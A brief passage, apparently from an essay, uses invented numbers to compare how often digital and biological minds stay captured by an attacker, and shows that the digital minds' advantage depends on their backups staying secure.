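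Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker captures 20% of free digital minds in each period and that 90% of captured ones recover. In the long run, about 18% are captured at any time. If the attacker captures only 2% of free biological minds per period but only 5% of captured ones recover, the captured share is 29%. The digital minds are therefore safer, even though each free one is ten times as likely to be captured in a given period. This advantage depends on their backups. If the attacker also gains control of those, no digital minds recover, and after 20 periods only about one in 90 of the free digital minds is still free.
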